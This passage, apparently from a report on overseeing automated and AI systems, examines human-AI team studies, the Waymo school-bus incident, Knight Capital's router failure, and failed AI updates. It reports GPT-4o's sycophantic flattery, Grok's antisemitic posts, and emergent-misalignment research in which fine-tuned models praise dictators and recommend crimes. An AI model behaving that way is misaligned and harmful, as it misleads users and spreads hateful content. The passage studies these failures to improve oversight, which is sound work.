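Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people were 81 percent accurate at classifying birds and the AI was 73 percent accurate, and together they reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 69 percent, less than the AI alone.

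Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can be effective: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The negative result concerns only the third, so it does not show that human oversight usually makes things worse. In the earlier head scan calculations, an overseer could catch most errors and still lower overall accuracy. Such oversight may be worth having if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than those it introduces.

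The positive result does not show that people detected errors either, since they could have improved by copying a more accurate AI every time. To test oversight directly, the researchers would have needed to separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. In most of the experiments, people also made each decision with advice from an AI rather than monitoring a system that acts by itself.

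Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argue that most participants had no opportunity to learn how to use either aid. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

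When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30 standard deviations, but that estimate rests on only 24 measurements and the true difference could be zero. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference.

These comparisons are between different experiments, and nobody had randomly assigned participants to work with or without feedback. The beer-review task shows why this matters. Participants got feedback after every review, and those with explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone, as Berger and colleagues would expect. But participants who had the AI's help without explanations did equally well. Feedback may be necessary for people to learn from explanations, but it does not guarantee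 that explanations will improve their performance.

### Confidence scores and where to look

An overseer can use confidence scores to decide which outputs to examine closely. The scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the AI is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. The AI in the review tasks was poorly calibrated at first, so Bansal, Wu and colleagues had to correct its scores.

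After this correction, the scores were informative. In both review tasks, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone who checked only those reviews would have come across nearly all of its mistakes with half the work. Treating low confidence as an objection gives a hit rate of 7/8 and a false-alarm rate of 18/42, so the score alone has a d′ of about 1.3. (With only eight errors, this is a rough figure.)

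The score could therefore have helped people detect errors. It is less clear how much they used it, because every participant who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the score from that of a second opinion. Clinicians in the knee-scan experiment also had confidence ratings, but the AI misled them most often where its confidence was lowest. Confidence scores also do not help people catch an error that the AI makes with high confidence, like the eighth error in each set.

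### Deciding before seeing the output

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Some of their 199 participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only on request. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation.

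Participants also liked the designs less, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. A department that introduced such a rule might therefore find it unpopular and least helpful to the people who most needed prompting. To establish that cognitive forcing improves detection, researchers must also show that people still accept correct advice.

The apartment experiments offer some support for this. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. This time, those who later saw its formula corrected the three-bathroom price as well as those who did not. Perhaps they had noticed the odd layout before the formula could distract them. However, the researchers compared this result with separate experiments whose procedures also differed in other ways.

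In a pilot for that experiment, people estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's answer, and moved on to the next apartment. Those who saw the two-part formula soon began to give first estimates closer to the model's answers, which they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the formula and started to apply it themselves. An overseer who works with the same AI for months could similarly start to judge cases as it does, so that even a judgement made before seeing its output is no longer independent of it. This may limit the benefit of reading a scan before seeing the AI's output, which was small in the mammography experiment that Pesapane led.

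### Practising on failures

Overseers may check more carefully if they have seen the system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses than the others did, but still didn't check all of it.

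This is good evidence that practice made people check more. People need to check an output to detect an error, but they may still fail to recognise it. The study, with 24 participants, is also too small to show how many more wrong diagnoses such training would catch. People who have seen a system fail may also just become more suspicious of every output.

What people practice on probably matters too. Clinicians in the knee-scan experiment saw examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand, and the AI still misled them. The production-line game suggests that practice should include enough failures, with immediate feedback, for people to learn what the failures have in common. Such training can help people detect errors only if the errors have a pattern, and an update to the system could make what they learned obsolete.

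### Showing the evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller, who helped develop the framework by Gaube and colleagues, has proposed that AI systems should often give no recommendation. Under his proposal, which he calls evaluative AI, a doctor considers several diagnoses and the system supplies evidence for and against each. The doctor has no answer to accept and so has to stay involved. Fok and Weld think this may reduce the tendency to fix on one option, but they consider it an example of cognitive forcing, which they warn demands more effort.

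As a partial test, the review experiments showed some participants both the words that supported the AI's answer and the words that supported the opposite answer. In the pilot, these participants seemed less likely to follow the AI's mistakes than people who saw only one side, but they also benefited less when it was right. In another version, the AI showed both sides only when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

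Showing both sides therefore mainly changed how willing people were to agree. Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out that someone who doubts the AI's answer must still find the right one. Their experiments only partly test Miller's proposal, because the AI always gave a recommendation as well. The proposal also suits only decisions that a person makes with an AI's help. If a system acts by itself and a person watches it, the overseer already has an output to judge and still needs some way to tell whether it is wrong.

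## A remote assistant's wrong answer to a robotaxi at a school bus

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs cars without a driver or anyone continuously monitoring them remotely. When a car's software cannot resolve an uncertainty, it can send a question to a remote assistant in an office, who may be in another state or country. On 12 January 2026, one of these assistants gave a wrong answer, and a car in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

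### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident, based partly on video.

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of an undivided street with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms were extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

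An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Nobody crashed. The other five vehicles that passed the bus presumably had human drivers, who broke the same law.

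The NTSB has not said why the car sent the question, why the assistant answered "No", what the assistant could see or how long the reply took. Shepardson (2026), *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, a Reuters report, says the passing vehicles prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The board has not yet determined a probable cause. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take one to two years.

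### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. His office published the replies in a file. It opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless-truck company Aurora, and includes a long letter from Waymo. Waymo summarised its position for the public in *Advice, not control* (2026).

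In its letter, Waymo explains that the software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when the car could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Some requests are simple questions, such as whether the car is clean, and others are for a path around an obstacle. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. After answering, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a question from another car.

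The software determines when these assistants get involved and what questions they receive, so they do not monitor the car in the sense used for other overseers. An assistant who gets a question about a bus has not been watching the car drive down the street and may have just finished helping a different car in another city.

The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant spends looking. Transmission accounts for little of that time, typically 150 milliseconds one way from the American centres and 250 from those in the Philippines. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo writes that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

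Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition and trains them with playbacks of recorded events, so the job evidently involves judging images of the road. Whether the Novi assistant had several seconds of video or a single frame matters a good deal, because a single frame may catch a flashing light while it is off.

Waymo describes the assistant's reply as advice that the software can use or reject. One of its examples concerns a path. An assistant suggests a route, and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car's sensors can check a route in this way, but they are less help with a factual answer. The software presumably asked about the signals because it could not settle the matter itself, which left it little with which to contradict the reply. If nothing stood in the car's way, a check for collisions would also have raised no objection to driving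 on. (This is an inference. The NTSB has not explained how the software weighed the "No".)

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, concludes that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That seems right, at least for factual answers. The senator's office also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Each seems unlikely. Only Waymo's overseas assistants lack US licences, and this one was in Michigan. A delay of 150 milliseconds hardly matters when both the car and the bus are stationary, although a frozen picture would matter.

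### Why the assistant may have answered "No"

Perhaps the assistant misperceived the scene. The light was good, but vehicles passing next to the bus may have briefly hidden the stop arms, and the assistant could have taken the stream of cars as a sign that the bus had finished loading. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) mentions that Waymo was working with the school district on tests of stop-arm lighting, so the company seems to take visibility seriously as a problem for its software or its staff.

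The wording of the prompt could also have led to the wrong answer, because it combines two questions. "No" is correct if the vehicle is not a school bus, and also if it is a school bus with its signals off. An assistant who saw the bus clearly could still have answered wrongly because they were unsure which vehicle "this" meant, thought the question was about turn signals, or simply pressed the wrong button.

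The assistant may also have been unaware that the answer would release the car. The question was about a fact and did not mention permission to drive. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a person who clearly saw flashing red lights would answer "Yes" whatever they expected the car to do next. But it could have affected how much doubt they were willing to tolerate when answering.

As with the head scans, the right amount of suspicion depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A wrong "No" may send a car past boarding children, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait needlessly.

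Suppose a wrong "No" is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong "Yes". The assistant should then answer "No" only if the chance of active signals is below about 0.1 percent. If the assistant believes that the car will double-check a "No" and reject nine out of ten wrong ones, a wrong "No" seems only 100 times as harmful, and the limit rises to about 1 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, but a false belief about the effect of an answer can make a conscientious person less careful in this way. In signal detection theory terms, the belief shifts their response criterion without changing their ability to detect the signals.

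Waymo's slogan "advice, not control" might encourage that belief. But the company's training includes lectures on what the software can do, and assistants must pass a test for each type of request before they handle live ones, so they have probably been told what follows a "No" at a school bus. They also have reasons to be both quick and careful, because Waymo scores them on handling time as well as correctness and immediately withdraws a person's certification for a mistake.

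Investigators could probably separate these explanations by showing the original images to other certified assistants, with the same prompt and no time limit. If nearly all answered "Yes", the likely cause would be a slip or a moment's inattention. If many answered "No", the fault would lie with the images or the wording. Investigators could also ask each assistant what the car does after either answer. The recordings needed for the first test may exist. On 3 December 2025, almost six weeks before the assistant in Novi answered "No", the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In it, the regulator asked for all video of remote assistance in school-bus incidents and for an account of how the company designs changes to the assistants' interface.

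### Whether "human error" is a fair label

The NTSB's preliminary report leaves the cause open and does not use the phrase "human error", although a School Bus Fleet headline attributes that finding to the board.

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where people focused on mistakes by operators and pilots that the design of the machines had helped cause.

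Parts of this fit the assistant in Novi. Waymo decided the question, what the assistant would see and what the car would do with the reply. The assistant could not influence any of these decisions. If Waymo decertifies the assistant, the next person will still get the same prompt and view.

The case for calling it the assistant's error is also strong. The assistant had to answer one question about something most drivers recognise at a glance, and the car was standing still, so there was no emergency. An operator at Three Mile Island had a much harder task, with many alarms sounding at once and a reactor in a confusing state. The assistant had accepted a job answering questions about traffic and could reasonably expect to be held accountable for the answers, provided they could see the bus properly and knew what the reply was for.

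Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the assistant met that proviso. Even if so, "human error" would explain the wrong answer better than it would explain the whole incident. The software had stopped the car because of the bus, and a single word from someone who was not at the scene was then enough to send it on. Waymo could have required a second opinion, or had the car wait until it detected that the stop arms were in. People who answer thousands of simple questions will sometimes get one wrong, and a designer can foresee this even if no assistant can predict when it will happen.

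(Nothing in Waymo's published comments blames the assistant. The label came from the trade press.)

### The fault Waymo had already repaired

By January, Waymo had been trying to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses for months. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and past its entire left side while students were getting off.

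The cause that Waymo found was an unforeseen effect of a software change. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had features to keep cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so it moved the car out of the way and illegally past the bus.

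Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall like this is mostly a formality, since the cars already had the update. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers do.

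Austin's school district was less confident. It had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply, and Waymo refused.

The district's proposal had the clear advantage of a predictable effect, since a car that is not on the street cannot pass a bus there. The effect of a software update is harder to predict because it depends on whether the engineers have found every way the problem arises. But withdrawing the cars also has drawbacks, and it may reduce safety. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and some of the lost rides would have gone to human drivers. A reader of Koopman's article similarly argues that a few rare failures may be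 worth accepting if there are far fewer deaths overall. Koopman suggests compromises, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using tracking apps to route them away from buses.

The incident of 12 January came about eight weeks after the update was complete and, as far as the NTSB's account shows, happened differently from the fault in the recall. The car waited, sent a question to a remote assistant and left after the reply. Correcting the rule about blocking buses would not have improved that reply. It might even have led to more such questions, since a car that no longer drives off by itself has more time to request help, though there is no public evidence that this happened. In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA had asked what criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus. Waymo's recall report, filed a week later, does not mention remote assistance.

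### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether an earlier recall had adequately fixed the problem. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents.

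Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The query is strong evidence that the update did not end the problem, but weaker evidence that it failed at what it was meant to do. Some of the later incidents may have had other causes, such as the wrong answer from Novi. The cars have also driven roughly eight times as much in term time since the fix as they did before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. There were then perhaps 35 school weeks up to early November 2026, and Waymo's weekly mileage had doubled to over four million by February. Even if the update prevented 80 percent of incidents per mile, there would still have been about 1.6 times as many incidents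 after it as before it.

This estimate assumes that NHTSA counted incidents up to November. If its count ended in late January, there would have been only about one and a half times as much driving after the fix as before it, and a majority of incidents in that period would mean that the update had cut the incident rate by at most a third. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

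Early in 2026, Koopman concluded that two of Waymo's fixes had failed, and asked how anyone could trust the next announcement that the problem was solved. The count of two is debatable, because although the district reported five incidents in November 2025 that followed a software update, Waymo was still installing its correction that month, and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. Koopman's question still applies, because Waymo expected its November update to be sufficient and its cars kept passing buses.

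The absence of citations since March is encouraging if it reflects the cars' behaviour, but it also suggests that citations continued for some months after the fix. Citations also depend on violations being detected. Austin's buses carry cameras that record violations automatically, while reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see them. Schools were also on holiday for part of the period since March.

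How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers is just as unsettled. Koopman's rough calculation made them perhaps ten times worse at school buses, while Waymo claimed they were better. The comparison lacks a figure for how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each car in December 2025. Broken down by date, it would also show whether the cars have passed a smaller share of the stopped buses they meet since the update.

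## Corrections that made a system's behaviour worse

The assistant in Novi could only answer a question, whereas Waymo's engineers could rewrite the software. They still did not foresee that a change to its traffic predictions would send cars past school buses. Staff at a stockbroker and two AI companies also had full power to change their systems but misjudged what a change would do. People in this position can be wrong about the system's current state, how a change will spread through it, or whether they can undo the change.

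### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, was automated trading software, not AI in today's sense. It took customers' orders, which Knight called "parent" orders, and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. The most detailed account of the router's failure on 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

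The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new router code to take part. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally used a share counter to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. If anything switched the function on again, it would keep trading regardless of how many shares the customer wanted.

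| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff emails that report the error "Power Peg disabled". |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Staff have received 97 of these emails and acted on none. Seven servers handle the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth runs Power Peg. |
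| 9:30 to about 10:15 a.m. | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading. In one attempted fix, they remove the new code from the seven working servers. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. |

While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

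Removing the new code made things worse because the incoming orders still carried the flag. The new code took the flag as a sign to use the new programme, while the old code took it as a sign to start Power Peg. Without the new code, the seven healthy servers began to do what the eighth was doing. If the router shared orders out evenly, the fault spread from one flagged order in eight to all of them. (The SEC's order gives neither the time of the removal nor its share of the loss.)

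Undoing the latest change was a reasonable first response, because the trouble began on the first day that customers used the new code. But it would have helped only if the new code had been at fault, and the staff did not know that the new code was working and the old code was still there.

They had little to go on. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The emails named the right function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. (Even someone who opened one might have taken "Power Peg disabled" as good news.)

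Staff could have put the new code back, but that would not have reversed trades already made with other firms. Knight lost roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran, so a five-minute repair would have cost about $50 million even if it was certain to work. Unless disconnecting the router would have cost more than that, they should have disconnected it before looking for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

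### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company wanted to improve the model's personality, but the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term user feedback.

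OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. Part of the model's training scores its responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

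OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used prepared prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh their unease against favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

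The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. People tend to rate flattering answers highly, so one would expect a model with this fault to score well. The test also measured much the same thing as the new training score, users' approval, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval was a misleading guide.

It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.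 But if the people who approved the release knew about the discussion, they had a much more specific warning than "slightly off".

In their defence, a vague feeling is poor evidence if testers have it about most updates, and neither account gives a figure for how often such feelings had been false alarms. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. This lower threshold for objecting should catch more bad updates but also delay some harmless ones.

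OpenAI reversed the update fairly quickly. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm while they prepared to restore the previous version. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

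But the version they restored had a similar fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version the company had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The company could restore the old software, but it had not known how sycophantic it was. The rollback also could not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

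### The instructions that Grok should not have received

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can call on it by tagging it in a post. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

In a statement on X, xAI traced the posts to a change it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The change affected code that ran before a post reached the chatbot, not the language model itself. It accidentally added a set of obsolete instructions to the ones Grok normally received. Staff noticed the bad responses the next morning and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change.

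xAI's engineers tested which parts of the instructions produced the behaviour and identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

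As at Knight, the engineers seem not to have known that obsolete code could still run. Even someone who read the revived instructions might have missed the danger, because matching a person's tone is good manners in a friendly conversation. The effect of the instructions depended on which posts Grok answered.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete, because the company had also changed Grok's public instructions that week. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a new line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, xAI added it on 6 July and removed it on the night of 8 July. The newspaper dates the start of the antisemitic posts to 8 July, which fits xAI's account better, but the line could have contributed. Since xAI removed both sets of instructions, the improvement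 afterwards cannot show which mattered. The company could find out by replaying the same threads with each set, with both and with neither. The historian Angus Johnston also disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into these posts, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* records.

Deleting the instructions was easy, and xAI tested the fix by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad responses, but the original responses had already spread. In a later statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI explained that when people asked its newest model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI had to adjust the instructions again.

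xAI was also changing Grok's instructions for other reasons. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a series of adjustments meant to move Grok to the political right, including new instructions on 11 July, and calls the July rollback temporary.

### When the change is to the model itself

Overseers can read the instructions a model is given, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is harder to inspect. It changes millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them what each one does. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects on a model's behaviour.

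In the best-known result, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 6,000 examples are enough to make a previously well-behaved model praise dictators and recommend crimes. Most of the effect disappears if the same code appears as material for a security course. A reviewer who looked only at the code therefore could not tell the harmful training set from the nearly harmless one.

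The 2026 study also tested ways to prevent or reverse the effect. Its researchers found a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated subjects and present before any fine-tuning, which they interpret as a kind of persona. Suppressing this activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. But editing the model's weights after fine-tuning left the bad disposition in place. A developer who discovers such a fault would do better to return to a saved copy of the model from before fine-tuning than to edit the fault out.

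In this study, a fixed amount of bad data did more damage when it was spread thinly over many subjects than when it was concentrated, which is the opposite of what developers might expect.

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour on other topics even when the training data contains no harmful answers. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained a small model to stop refusing requests on one topic, and it also refused fewer requests about bias and cybersecurity. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes how a narrow stance that developers choose deliberately can similarly spread to a model's wider ideology.

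Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to fine-tuning eroding the internal structures that keep a model aligned, whereas the persona study suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a persona already present in the model. Which explanation is right affects whether a repair should rebuild those structures or suppress the persona. Early warning may be possible, because the persona study found a link to broad misalignment in the first step of fine-tuning. However, these experiments mostly used training data chosen to provoke the effect, so they do not show how often ordinary updates cause it.

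### Whether these were failures of testing

Someone could object that none of this is about oversight, because Knight, OpenAI and xAI released changes they had not tested properly, and better testing would have prevented all three incidents.

Much of this is right. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the events of 1 August. OpenAI had no test for the fault its update introduced. xAI says it thoroughly tests each new version of its language model, but the July change did not involve a new version and may not have gone through those tests.

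The SEC separately faulted Knight for having no procedures to guide its staff during an incident. A correct installation would have prevented the emergency, but once it began the staff were overseers, because they were watching a running system, knew that something was wrong and could act. They needed to know which code was on which server and what the flag would do if they removed the new code. More tests of the new code would not have told them this, because the new code worked.

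At OpenAI, the test results conflicted with the testers' assessments, and somebody had to decide which to believe. Gaube and colleagues count having a system retrained as an intervention, so deciding whether to release a retrained model is part of overseeing it. Testing is one way to learn what an intervention will do before making it.

Still, the objection is useful because not every software bug is a failure of oversight. The technician who missed the eighth server made an installation mistake. That mistake became an oversight problem at 8:01 on 1 August, when people who could have acted on it began to receive evidence of it.

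### Staged release and rehearsed rollback

In a staged release, developers give a change to a small share of users or machines, look at what happens and then extend it. This limits the harm from a bad change and can reveal effects that nobody predicted.

Knight installed its code in stages, a few servers at a time. It learned nothing from this because the orders that would trigger the fault did not arrive until the exchange's programme started on 1 August. OpenAI's A/B test was also a small first stage, and the fault was probably visible during it, but the company was measuring whether people liked the model. A staged release is informative only if the fault can appear during the early stages and somebody is looking for it.

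Rare faults are likely to slip through in any case. If a fault occurs in a fraction f of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one conversation in a million, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of showing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had one conversation a week, the fault would occur about 500 times a week after the full release.

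A small fault can also go unnoticed until another change makes it worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8 percent of requests for one of the company's models to the wrong servers. On 29 August engineers changed how the system distributed requests among servers, and many more users began to get worse answers. The change caused harm only because the fault already existed, so testing it on a copy of the system without the fault would not have revealed the problem.

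Rollback is the usual remedy when a staged release has not caught a fault, but it is itself an intervention and can spoil what was working, as in the repair-and-spoil formula earlier. Knight's attempted fix was effectively a rollback. It failed because it restored the old code while incoming orders still carried the new flag. A rehearsal using such orders would probably have revealed the problem, but one using the previous week's orders would not.

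A rehearsal also shows how long a rollback takes. A company that knows it will need 24 hours can prepare a stopgap, such as the change OpenAI made to its system prompt, and test that as well.

The effects of stopping a system are usually easier to predict than the effects of repairing it. When xAI disabled Grok on X, users temporarily lost a chatbot and the offensive replies stopped. Stopping has more serious consequences for a broker with customers' orders to fill or a hospital with scans waiting. The organisation should therefore work out in advance what stopping would do and who may order it, because there is little time to do so in an emergency.

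### Testing the change and simulating its effects

Developers can test an intervention by removing its parts and seeing what changes, as xAI did after the fact. A case at Anthropic in April 2026 shows why this is worth doing beforehand. To make its programming assistant, Claude Code, less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of the assistant's messages. Several weeks of tests before release showed no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the system prompt to see what each did, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company promises to test each line of future changes, and to use gradual releases and trial periods for any change that might make the assistant less capable.

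Testing one part at a time can miss faults that arise from combinations. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial, and Anthropic found that its length limit did harm when combined with other changes to the instructions. Even ten changes allow 1,023 possible combinations, so developers have to guess which combinations matter.

Some faults also occur only in circumstances that testers rarely create. Another of Anthropic's changes was meant to clear the assistant's old reasoning just once after a user had been away for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later step, and the assistant became forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

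Replaying known failures, as xAI did, shows only that those particular failures are gone. Knight had made a similar mistake in 2011, after one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to generate prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight made changes to prevent that exact problem from recurring but did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders.

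OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with an unreleased model. Engineers take a real conversation with identifying details removed and delete the old model's last answer. The new model then answers the same message. Other AI models check these answers for known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new ones. After the release, the engineers run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurately the simulation predicted the model's behaviour.

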